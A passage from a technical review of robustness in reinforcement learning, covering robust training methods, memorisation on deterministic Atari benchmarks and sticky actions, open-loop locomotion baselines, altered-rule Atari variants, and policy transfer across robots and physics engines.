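Herremans and colleagues reused RARL's mass and friction changes on Hopper, which guards against choosing parameters that favour their method. But they tuned the planner by hand until robustness stopped improving, which can only be measured by running perturbed tests. They describe no separate set of perturbations for tuning, so the final sweeps may not be fully independent of it. The study also covers only two fairly simple tasks.

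Planning at every step is also slow. On Hopper, one decision took 0.09 seconds on a fast graphics card, while a control step in that task lasts 0.008 seconds. A real robot with the same control step would need decisions about eleven times faster. The method planned only 20 steps ahead in the timing run, but 40 in the robustness tests.

### Practice or robustness?

A robust method can score well because its policy tolerates unfamiliar physics, or because the test physics was familiar from training. At first sight, the RRLS results fit the second explanation. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the parameter sets used in the test, and they had the two highest means on all five tasks. RARL and action-robust training faced other kinds of disturbances, and both had lower means than TD3 on most tasks. TD3 was at a particular disadvantage on Hopper, where it trained with a torso heavier than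 any in the test.

Training on varied physics can't explain every result in that table, though. On Ant, domain randomisation could sample the whole uncertainty set, but its worst case was only 20, while M2TD3 reached 2,323 on the same set. Differences in the code could account for some of that gap, but the most likely cause is that M2TD3 concentrates on the worst parameters. EPOpt's mixed record also suggests that access to varied physics doesn't guarantee a good policy.

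The best evidence for real robustness comes from methods that did not vary the physics parameters during training. RARL trained its policies only against pushes, yet they coped better than TRPO's with new masses and friction. The post-hoc planner improved policies that had trained only in the nominal environment. In RobustRLlib, the family of methods that includes ATLA gained 5.5 points under shifts that were nearly all physical, even though ATLA's adversary alters only the robot's observations (the reservation about longer training still applies). RARL's advantage against a newly trained adversary is weaker evidence, because it mostly reflects practice. Pinto and colleagues attributed it to having trained against similar adversaries.

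RobustRLlib's test of domain randomisation lies between these cases. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, DR-SAC trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength each varied between 0.9 and 1.1 times the default. The test changes the same three properties, with Q1 at the edge of the training range and Q4 four times as far from the default. Good scores beyond Q1 therefore require some extrapolation, but only in properties that varied during training. A harder test would vary those three properties in training and then change a different one, such as friction or the mass of one leg.

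So robust methods do better partly because they trained on conditions like those in the test and partly because they tolerate change better. Their largest advantages in these studies appear where training covered the test conditions. An engineer who can measure a robot's likely range of loads should therefore train on that range, even if the benefit doesn't extend to other changes. For changes that nobody anticipated, a better estimate of the benefit is the gain of roughly 5 to 7 points out of 100 that the online methods showed in RobustRLlib, though some of that gain also comes from training on similar conditions.

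### What robustness costs in normal conditions

Few of these comparisons report how much performance the robust methods lose in the nominal environment. In the RARL study, the largest loss was about 1%, and two tasks improved. Gu and colleagues saw something similar with PCRPO, an algorithm that also has to respect safety limits. It performed better with disturbances during training and testing than without them, and they suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance can help learning. These cases show that a trade-off between robustness and nominal performance is not inevitable, but they come from particular algorithms and mild enough disturbances.

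The RRLS figures cover only the mean and the worst case over each uncertainty set, so they can't settle whether methods built for robustness hold up better. On Hopper, the default torso mass lies outside the set, so the nominal environment would itself fall outside the training conditions for domain randomisation and M2TD3. The figures do show how much mean performance is lost by guarding against the worst case instead of maximising the mean. In Zouitine and colleagues' unnormalised scores, M2TD3's mean was 26% below that of domain randomisation on Ant, 35% below on HalfCheetah and 29% below on Hopper. Its worst case was much better on Ant but not measurably better on HalfCheetah or Hopper.

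The post-hoc planner's radius r controls the trade-off directly. Herremans and colleagues raised it step by step until the return under default physics collapsed, then made the planner stop earlier when its models disagreed, and repeated the process. On Hopper with a changed torso mass, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but at 0.12 the planner was so pessimistic that performance declined. The planner leaves the underlying policy unchanged, so an operator who finds it too cautious can reduce the radius or switch the planner off without retraining.

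## What does a deterministic game benchmark fail to detect?

The tests described so far changed the robot or its environment. The original Atari suite was identical in every episode, so some fixed sequence of actions could score as high as any policy that responds to the screen.

Even the games' apparent randomness repeats if a program always starts on the same frame and takes the same actions. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that Atari programmers generated pseudo-random numbers from a starting value stored on the cartridge. The sequence advanced once per frame, even on the title screen, so human players got different numbers depending on how long they took to start.

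### The Brute

Machado and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this repeatability. It stores a tree of histories. A history lists everything that has happened since the episode began,

h_t = a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_t, o_t,

where each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed it. Because the game is deterministic, a branch of the tree amounts to a sequence of actions, and trying it once shows exactly where it leads. In each episode the Brute does the following:

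1. It starts at the root of the tree and, at each history, takes the action with the highest stored value.
2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. If this leads off the known tree, no action there has a stored value, so it continues at random.
3. When the episode ends, it adds the new branch to the tree and works backwards along it, updating the value of each action.

The update is

q(h, a) = r + max over b of q(h′, b),

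where r is the reward that followed action a, h′ is the resulting history, and b ranges over the actions available there. Untried actions count as minus infinity. The stored value is thus the most that the Brute has ever collected after taking that action at that point.

Suppose the Brute's best episode so far scored 500 points. It replays that episode until a random action interrupts it, say at the 300th decision. If the new ending brings the total to 520, the next episode follows the new branch. If the total falls below 500, the next episode returns to the old one. Random actions make up less than 1% of decisions and become rarer at histories the Brute has visited often, so it searches close to the best path it knows. Machado and colleagues note that this suits Atari games, where most individual actions have little effect.

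The Brute learns nothing general about a game. It stores two histories as unrelated entries in its tree even when they end in identical screens. Yet in an earlier comparison by Bellemare and colleagues, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### Memorisation in a trained agent

The Brute memorises by design, but an ordinary learning method can memorise too. Hausknecht and Stone tested two agents produced by an evolutionary method called NEAT on 61 games under several kinds of disturbance. The one they call memorizing-NEAT evolved in fully deterministic games. The other, randomized-NEAT, evolved in the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each frame.

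Memorizing-NEAT scored higher than randomized-NEAT without disturbance, but a random-action rate of 0.5%, or about one random action every three seconds at 60 frames a second, drastically reduced its performance. Randomly repeating the previous action, instead of taking an arbitrary one, reduced memorizing-NEAT's performance as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT. The results come from a single evaluation of each game at each setting, pooled into standardised scores. They show a large overall difference between the two agents, but not its size in any particular game.

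### Sticky actions

Sticky actions build this random repetition into the suite. If the agent chooses action a_t at frame t, the game executes

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς,

A_t = A_(t−1) with probability ς,

where A_(t−1) is the action it executed in the previous frame and ς is the repeat probability. A new action therefore starts k frames late with probability ς^k·(1 − ς). With ς = 0.25, it starts on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in about 19%. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame, which is about 6 milliseconds. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page explains that 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag.

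Even delays this short can defeat an algorithm that memorises action sequences. A sequence that changes action 20 times has only a 0.3% chance (0.75 to the power of 20) of running without a delay. Each delay that alters the screen puts the Brute on a different branch, where it must learn a separate continuation.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate from the screen how much reward will follow each action. Sarsa(λ) makes similar estimates with a linear formula based on hand-designed features describing the relative positions of coloured shapes. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, first with ς = 0, then with ς = 0.25.

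| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, and on Asterix and Space Invaders it fell from first place to last. A deterministic benchmark can therefore rank a memorised sequence above a policy that corrects its errors, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of agent earned it.

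With sticky actions, DQN's scores changed by between −11% and +2%. None of these differences is clearly larger than the variation between its five training runs, so they don't show that its deterministic scores were inflated. Sarsa(λ) lost 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders, more than the variation between its 24 runs would explain, and it fell behind DQN on Space Invaders. But late actions can make a game harder even for an agent that has memorised nothing. Machado and colleagues also compared their sticky-action results on 60 games with published scores, and found lower performance for the two learning algorithms in only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the player must get a paddle to a moving ball in time, so delays are likely to lower scores.

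DQN and Sarsa(λ) had not memorised sequences, probably in part because both explored. Even with ς = 0, they took a random action at 1% of decisions, including in scored episodes. So, unlike memorizing-NEAT, they never trained in perfectly repeatable games.

Later results also suggest that learned agents depended little on determinism. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and a successor called Rainbow, but Rainbow still outscored DQN. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human baseline with sticky actions, although its mean score fell slightly. Part of that agent learns by predicting which action it took, and the paper attributes the lower score to sticky actions making some of those training labels wrong.

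In these experiments, as in Machado and colleagues', the agents were trained and scored in the same setting. The results show that the algorithms can learn about as well when actions sometimes arrive late, but not how a policy trained without delays would perform if delays appeared afterwards.

Memorisation can also invalidate tests of other kinds of robustness. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose observations an attacker can alter. They use sticky actions in Pong and Freeway because, without them, an agent could win by replaying a successful sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

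### Why random starts are not enough

An older remedy was to vary the start. The researchers who introduced DQN began each test episode with a random number of idle steps, from 0 to 30. This gives at most 31 different starts, and the game is still deterministic after each one. A memoriser can store an action sequence for each start and use the first few screens to tell which one applies. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. Machado and colleagues conclude that methods like the Brute still perform well under this protocol.

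Hausknecht and Stone's results seem to contradict this. Idle periods of up to 499 frames changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But memorizing-NEAT had evolved from a single start. Random starts expose a memoriser that trained without them, but one that trained with them can learn a sequence for each. The long idle periods also hurt randomized-NEAT considerably, so they didn't distinguish the two agents well. The pendulum is different because its starting tilt can take any value within a range and even a tiny error grows, so no short list of recorded sequences would cover every start.

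Another option is to start from positions taken from human games. These can be very different from the usual opening, but the game is still deterministic from there on. Scores also become hard to compare, because an agent that starts halfway through a game of Pong can't reach the 21 points available in a full game.

Other methods prevent exact replay by adding randomness throughout the episode, but they have drawbacks. Replacing some actions with random ones is harsh in a game such as Q*bert, where a single wrong jump can take the player off the edge of a pyramid. Making each action last a random number of frames changes only its timing, but the agent can't react until the action ends. With sticky actions, a Q*bert agent can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the previous jump will probably not continue long enough to carry it over the edge.

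### Settings in current research

Atari researchers still use both deterministic and sticky-action settings. EnvPool, a library that provides the games, leaves sticky actions off by default, while *Dopamine* turns them on. Castro (2025) writes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most implementations still begin with up to 30 idle steps.

Several recent papers follow Machado and colleagues' recommendation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses a repeat probability of 0.25, as does *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026), which covers 57 games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses the same probability and adds random idle steps.

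Deterministic games remain common in Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits training to about two hours of play on each of 26 games. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that all its games are deterministic and adds a 1% chance of a random action. *JEDI* (2026) reports its main results on the deterministic versions and separately tests three games where each action lasts a random number of frames. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), one group of evaluations needed random idle steps because all 20 test episodes could otherwise have followed the same trajectory.

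The repeat probability for sticky actions can vary even within a paper. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0 in some of its Pong experiments and 0.25 in others. The Farama Foundation warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance, so two Atari scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same repeat probability.

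### Disturbed actions, unchanged rules

Sticky actions randomly change when an agent's action takes effect but leave the game's rules unchanged. If the game's program computes the next state as s′ = f(s, A), the executed action A becomes random while f stays the same, so the ball still bounces at the same angles and the enemies still follow the same rules. In the terms Zhao and colleagues use for robots, this is actuator noise. A heavier torso changes f, so coping with sticky actions does not show that an agent can cope with altered physics.

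A maze experiment shows how much such a test can miss. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect rewarding objects and avoid harmful ones, with a maximum return of 2.1 per maze. Agents trained on only 10 mazes earned the full 2.1 on those mazes but about −0.1 on new ones, whereas agents trained on 10,000 mazes earned 2.1 on both.

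Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents in the training mazes with sticky actions, which had been absent during training. At every repeat probability they tried, the two groups scored nearly the same. A repeated action moved an agent only slightly off course, and its network could still choose a good action from there. Unlike the Brute, the agents trained on 10 mazes could therefore correct their errors, but only in mazes they already knew. Random starting positions didn't reveal the problem either. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate mazes or levels, even when the environment is already random.

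## Is the trouble determinism, discrete actions or fixed parameters?

The original Atari suite had deterministic transitions, discrete actions and fixed parameters, any of which could make its scores a poor guide to robustness. Other benchmarks have only some of these properties, which helps separate their effects.

### Walking without feedback about balance

The standard MuJoCo tasks also have deterministic transitions, so they too may reward policies that make little use of what they observe. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this with a controller that never receives the robot's height, tilt or speed. For each joint i, it computes a target position

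q_i(t) = a_i·sin(ψ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i,

where a_i sets the size of the swing, b_i its centre and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The phase ψ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward and push back at different rates. All joints share the same two speeds. The controller could compute every target before the episode begins. A search algorithm tunes its dozen or so numbers using only the total return of each episode. On average, PPO's networks have about 800 times as many parameters and SAC's about 27,000 times as many.

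The table gives average returns over ten seeds, with a training budget of one million steps.

| Task | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three of the five tasks, and Raffin and colleagues describe the two as comparable overall. SAC was far ahead of both on every task except Swimmer. (PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

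PPO was a fairly weak baseline in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues' PPO policies earned 3,725 on Walker2d, about twice what PPO earned here. On Ant and Hopper, the oscillators' returns were only modestly above the roughly 1,000 earned by standing still. With three times the search budget, they rose to 2,130 on Ant and 2,056 on Hopper.

The controller also isn't fully open-loop, because a PD controller at each joint uses the joint's actual angle and velocity to convert the target position into a torque. A leg that lags behind its target gets a stronger push, but nothing responds when the torso starts to tip. Raffin and colleagues treat the PD controllers as part of the environment, because real robots usually accept position commands. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can collect a fair amount of reward on these tasks without feedback about balance. It doesn't show that a recorded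 list of torques would do as well, and on the pendulum such a recording failed within two seconds.

In the same study, Raffin and colleagues tested the controllers with faulty sensors by adding noise to the first number in the observation, or replacing it with zero or a constant value of five. SAC's performance fell rapidly. PPO and ARS, a method that trains linear policies by random search, also lost performance, but less. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use that sensor, but they did lose performance when random pushes of 5 newtons hit the robot about 50 times per episode.

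SAC did not need the faulty sensor. When Raffin and colleagues trained it with noise on that input, it learned to ignore the sensor and became much less sensitive to the noise. Nothing in ordinary training discouraged it from relying on the sensor, which was always accurate. The original failure occurred under observation noise, not changed physics, but it arose in a similar way, because the policy had come to depend on something that never varied in training.

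### Two hardware tests with opposite results

Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC and the oscillators in simulation for a real, cat-sized four-legged robot that drives its eight joints through springs. Their simulator modelled the springs but not the dynamics of the motors, so the dynamics changed when they moved to hardware. They used no randomisation in training. The table gives average speeds over ten test episodes.

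| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

SAC performed best in simulation but worse than the oscillators on the real robot. Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to rapidly changing commands, which made the robot move jerkily and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators' commands are smooth by design. The two controllers differ in smoothness as well as in their use of feedback, so a closed-loop policy with smoother commands might have transferred well.

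On another robot, feedback made the difference between rolling and not rolling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion* (2016), Zhang, Geng and colleagues studied SUPERball, a robot made of six rods held together by 24 elastic cables, which rolls when its motors shorten some of the cables. They trained closed-loop policies in simulation, recorded the average actions of the best one, and replayed them without sensor input. They also tested a fixed sequence that engineers designed by hand. The table gives the average distance in metres that the simulated robot travelled in one minute.

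| Condition | Policy, full observation | Policy, accelerometers only | Replayed actions | Hand-designed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 25.3 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 10.3 |
| Twice Earth's gravity | 27.6 | 30.1 | 24.9 | 9.8 |
| One tenth of Earth's gravity | 19.5 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Uphill | 18.5 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Heavier robot with slower motors | 12.5 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 10.6 |

Under training conditions, the recording performed as well as the policy it came from, so the usual score could not distinguish them. The recording also performed fairly well when gravity changed. On the heavier robot, its distance fell by 96%, while the policy's fell by about half.

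These figures don't show that open-loop control is fragile in general. The hand-designed sequence was slow, but it moved the heavier robot as far as the normal one. Feedback didn't always help either. With the policy that used only accelerometers, the robot barely moved in weak gravity, probably because an accelerometer's reading depends on gravity as well as on the robot's motion.

The accelerometer policy rolled the real SUPERball about 12, 9 and 8 metres in three trials of 100 seconds each. The replayed actions produced no useful movement. Friction in the real cable system kept the motors from reaching their commanded positions on time. The policy responded by holding its commands for longer, whereas the replay moved on to the next command.

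Differences in training may explain why closed-loop control succeeded on SUPERball and failed on the quadruped. For SUPERball, Zhang, Geng and colleagues added noise to the policy's sensor readings during training and replaced any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The quadruped's SAC policy had neither protection. In both cases, performance in the simulator did not predict which controller would fail on the real robot.

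### Better policies from deterministic simulators

If deterministic transitions made policies fragile, training in a deterministic simulator should always produce fragile policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed their walker's falls on a narrow range of starting states, and tested that explanation by widening the range. In some episodes the walker began lying on the ground, so the policy had to learn to get up as well as walk. They also adjusted the reward and stopped ending episodes when the walker fell.

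They then trained the hopper and the walker in three ways: with episodes that ended at a fall, without that rule but from the usual narrow range of starting states, and from varied starting states. To test the policies, they pushed each robot with an external force for half a second and measured how far it travelled. Training had included no such pushes. The policies trained from varied starts did best, although the simulator was as deterministic as before. The comparison with the standard tasks involves several changes at once, but the last two training conditions differ mainly in where the robot starts.

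Varying the starting position worked better against memorisation here than in the Atari tests, because a walker that may start upright or on the floor faces too many situations to handle with memorised sequences.

Training with noise doesn't always improve performance under noise. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built simplified grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in which they could calculate every transition probability. They created noisier versions by adding random amounts to those probabilities. They trained one group of agents in a noisy version and another in the original, then tested both in the noisy version. In several of the 60 game variants, the agents trained without the added noise scored higher.

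Bono and colleagues attribute the result to exploration. When both groups had tried much the same actions in the same states, training without noise worked as well or better. When the agents trained without noise had missed some of the state-action pairs the other group tried, training with noise worked better. Even without added noise, Pac-Man was not deterministic, because its ghosts moved at random, and most of the agents stored their estimates in tables instead of neural networks. The experiment therefore can't show how DQN would behave on the Atari suite, but it is a counterexample to the idea that training in a less random environment must produce a less robust policy.

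### What a discrete choice does to an error

An agent with discrete actions often computes a score for each action and takes the highest. Suppose that it scores "left" at 5.0 and "right" at 4.6, and that a disturbance changes each score by at most ε. "Left" remains the choice as long as

2ε < 5.0 − 4.6,

so any error below 0.2 has no effect at all. If the scores were 5.0 and 4.9, an error of 0.2 could reverse the choice, and a cart that should go left would get a full push to the right. A continuous policy responds in proportion. With the pendulum controller u = −12·θ − 3·θ′, misreading the tilt by 0.01 radians changes the torque by 0.12 newton-metres, whether or not the decision was close.

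A reversed choice need not do much harm. Suppose every computed score is within ε of the action's true value. The policy chooses the action with the highest score, which can be at most ε too high, while the best action's score can be at most ε too low, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Getting a close decision wrong therefore usually loses little, although small losses can add up over an episode. Changed physics is more dangerous because it can make the scores badly wrong. If the floor has become slippery, the action with the highest score by a wide margin may be the one that causes a fall.

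Rounding to a few actions can thus hide an error or magnify it, and which happens more often depends on the task. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. It restricted four continuous-control algorithms, including PPO and SAC, to two commands per motor, full power in one direction or the other. On most of the Control Suite tasks it tested, the restricted policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

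Optimal control theory explains why so coarse a policy can work. A torque a usually enters the equations of motion linearly, so its contribution to future reward at a given moment has the form c·a, where c depends on the state. If the reward ignores effort and a must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is 1 when c is positive and −1 when it is negative. With a penalty of k·a², the quantity to maximise becomes

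c·a − k·a²,

which is highest at a = c/(2k), provided that this is within the limits. Moderate torques then become worthwhile. The experiments agree with this. On a cart-pole task with such a penalty, the two-command policy swung the pole up and balanced it, but lost reward because it couldn't push gently while holding it still.

Seyde and colleagues also found that ordinary continuous policies often output extreme commands even when they weren't restricted to them. A benchmark with continuous actions can therefore produce policies that behave much like discrete ones, so action type is less likely to be the main difference between MuJoCo and Atari. The comparison gave similar results with degraded sensors and altered environment parameters. But the researchers appear to have trained the policies in each altered environment, so the result doesn't show which kind of policy would better tolerate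 an unexpected change.

### Action type and physics can vary separately

Researchers can change a benchmark's action type without changing its physics, and the reverse. All four combinations exist.

| | Fixed parameters or rules | Varied parameters or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions | standard Atari games | Packer and colleagues' CartPole |
| Continuous actions | standard MuJoCo tasks, Atari with a continuous joystick | Packer and colleagues' Hopper |

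CartPole is the clearest case of discrete actions with variable physics. The agent can only push left or right, but Packer and colleagues changed the strength of the push and the length and mass of the pole.

*CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024), the continuous version of the Arcade Learning Environment, has the opposite combination. The rules of the game stay the same, but the agent outputs three numbers: how far to move the joystick, in which direction, and how hard to press the fire button. A threshold then converts these into one of the original eighteen events. With the threshold at 0.5, moving the joystick right by 0.49 does nothing, moving it by 0.51 sends the player right, and pushing it all the way to 1 has no further effect. Most errors in the joystick position therefore have no effect, but a tiny one near the threshold can change the action as much as if the agent had chosen a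 different discrete action.

In CALE's main comparison, SAC with the continuous joystick scored well below DQN with discrete actions. Farebrother and Castro think the most likely reason is that earlier researchers had tuned DQN, but not SAC, for these games. A discrete version of SAC did even worse than the continuous one, so the gap doesn't show that continuous actions are a handicap. None of these experiments tested a trained agent on a changed game.

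Memorisation also occurs with both kinds of action. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) limited the number of random seeds used to set up training episodes, then tested the agents on 100 other seeds. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with discrete actions, agents did worse on new starts than on familiar ones until they had about ten training seeds. On Thrower, a simulated arm with continuous actions that throws a ball at a target, five seeds were enough to close the gap. With more targets, the gap persisted even with 100 seeds. There was no gap on the ordinary version of CartPole, which is discrete, or on Reacher, which is continuous. The difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the type of action.

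Even the agents that handled new starts well were not robust to noisy observations. Thrower agents trained on 100 seeds averaged −50 on new starts, compared with −99 for agents trained on a single seed. When noise with a variance of 0.2 was added to their observations, the 100-seed agents' average fell to −94.

To test the effect of action type properly, a researcher would train the same algorithm on two versions of a task, for example cart-pole with only two possible pushes and cart-pole with any push in between, then freeze both sets of policies and vary the pole's mass. No published study appears to have done this. Discrete actions may make some policies more or less fragile, but existing evidence doesn't suggest that they explain what fixed benchmarks miss.

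### Atari games with altered rules

Changing a game's rules after training with sticky actions shows whether agents remain fragile once determinism is gone.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made such changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Many make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, all the cars stand still. A version of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels.

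The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play, with a 25% chance of a repeated action. Delfosse and colleagues then tested six standard algorithms on variations of 17 games. Every algorithm's overall score fell. On a set of 15 variations, one per game, IMPALA held up best of the six, yet it still lost more than half its score on ten of them. (Its scores on the altered games nevertheless remained above the human reference level on average.)

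In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the paddle. Earlier work by the same group had found agents doing this. HackAtari includes a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The ball is no harder to hit, but the paddle's position no longer matches the ball's height. Sticky actions would not expose this habit, because they delay the agent's moves and don't change the opponent's behaviour.

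About 130 people also played the 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the variations, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. These scores are good evidence that most of the variations are not inherently harder. They are less fair as a comparison between people and agents, because only the people could keep learning during the test, and they always played the variation last.

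Delfosse and colleagues selected the 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and people were expected to hold steady or improve. As with Packer and colleagues' parameter ranges, the size of the average drop partly reflects that choice. The changes also differ from those in a robot test. New colours alter only the observation, and a new maze or opponent changes the rules more than a somewhat heavier leg does.

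Colours don't explain all the failures. Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions of objects instead of the raw screen. These agents were largely unaffected by colour changes but still lost much of their score on most variations that altered the game's logic. The most robust of them, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games.

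### The same game on a second robot

Physical parameters can change even in Atari if a robot works the joystick. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built such a robot in *Physical Atari*. A camera films a small screen showing the game, and three motors move an ordinary joystick and press its button. The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to what appears on the screen, not counting the time the agent needs to choose an action.

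Javed and colleagues trained agents on six games with this equipment for six hours each and saved the resulting policies. They then tested every policy twice, once on the robot and joystick it had learned with and once on a second set built to the same design. The games and the eighteen discrete actions were the same in both tests. In MuJoCo terms, the actuator's parameters had changed slightly.

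All six policies did worse on the second robot. Javed and colleagues plot the results for each game but don't give the drop as a percentage. They report that it was largest in games that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Choosing from a fixed list of actions did not prevent this, because the right action at slightly the wrong moment still loses the point.

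If the two robots were interchangeable, all six games would go worse on the second only 1 time in 64, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the second robot might be worse at playing. Training policies on the second robot and moving them to the first would settle that. When Javed and colleagues let the agents continue learning after the switch on Pong and Kangaroo, the agents improved, which makes it less likely that the second robot's limits caused the whole drop.

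The result also separates the effect of noise from the effect of changed parameters. The first robot's motors and camera must have varied a little from moment to moment, so its agents never trained in a perfectly repeatable world. But they trained with only that robot, and its small variations didn't prepare them for the constant differences between it and another robot.

### Which reading of the claim the evidence favours

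The evidence best supports the view that benchmarks omit the changes that matter because they keep parameters and rules fixed. Agents trained with sticky actions failed when a game's rules changed, and agents trained on one physical robot did worse on its twin, although neither training environment was deterministic. MuJoCo policies, which use continuous actions, show the same problem when masses change. But "parameters" has to be understood broadly, because a policy can also come to rely on an opponent's habits or a sensor's reliability if these stay constant in training.

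Deterministic benchmarks do hide fragility, but only some kinds of it. Deterministic transitions made the Brute look skilled, and adding noise showed that it wasn't. The same noise barely affected DQN's performance, and it would not reveal that a Pong agent relies on the wrong paddle. The MuJoCo walker that fell was fragile because it had been trained on too few states, and Rajeswaran and colleagues corrected much of that without making the simulator random.

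The evidence also supports the reading about rankings. SAC and the oscillators swapped places on the quadruped, and two controllers that had tied performed differently on a heavier SUPERball. RARL and TRPO earned almost the same return on Hopper with default physics, and RARL's advantage appeared only in the sweep. In all three cases, the comparison came out differently when the robot or its surroundings changed, not when noise was added to each step.

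The standard MuJoCo tasks keep their parameters just as fixed as the Atari games do. Moving from Atari to MuJoCo, or adding sticky actions to either, would not fix the main omission, which is that policies aren't tested under changed parameters. To test this, a benchmark has to change something after training that was constant while the policy learned.

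## What does a good simulated result leave unshown?

A parameter sweep varies quantities that stayed constant during training, but only those the simulator has parameters for. The simulator computes the next state as s′ = f_θ(s, a), and the sweep changes θ but not f. A real robot follows a different rule, which f_θ may not match for any θ. For example, if the simulated motors respond instantly and the real ones respond late, no choice of mass or friction removes the difference. A mass sweep would never rank the high-gain pendulum controller below the low-gain one, but a lag of 0.15 seconds reverses their order.

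Contact is a common source of such errors. Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues explain in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* that current contact models often oversimplify or relax basic physical principles. The MuJoCo engine resolves contacts by convex optimisation with soft constraints, while the Bullet and ODE engines use hard contacts. One common formulation gives unrealistic friction and inaccurate sliding. A tester can change the friction coefficient in any of these engines, but not the equation that uses it.

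Fitting the simulator to a particular robot helps. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) compares two policies for a four-legged robot, one trained in an ordinary simulation and the other in a simulation fitted to real data. Both had to accelerate from a standstill to 4 metres per second. On the real robot, the first policy's knee commands and torques differed from those in simulation, and it performed worse. Training in the fitted simulation substantially reduced this problem, although both policies still had trouble swinging the legs forward quickly enough.

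### Moving a policy to another physics engine

Switching physics engines changes f itself without the expense of a robot. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) took five tasks that exist in two or three engines and tested each policy in every version of its task. They trained 100 policies from different seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and engine, and ran each policy 100 times per version. The table gives average returns for three of the tasks. The maximum return for the inverted pendulum was 200.

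| Task and algorithm | Trained in MuJoCo: tested in MuJoCo → Bullet | Trained in Bullet: tested in Bullet → MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | 199 → 112 | 182 → 2 |
| Inverted pendulum, SAC | 199 → 130 | 153 → 2 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 17 → 105 | 175 → 6 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,709 → 1,141 | 1,855 → 95 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,762 → 401 | 1,488 → 112 |
| Ant, TD3 | 600 → 345 | 2,012 → −1,407 |
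| Ant, SAC | 138 → 448 | 956 → −155 |

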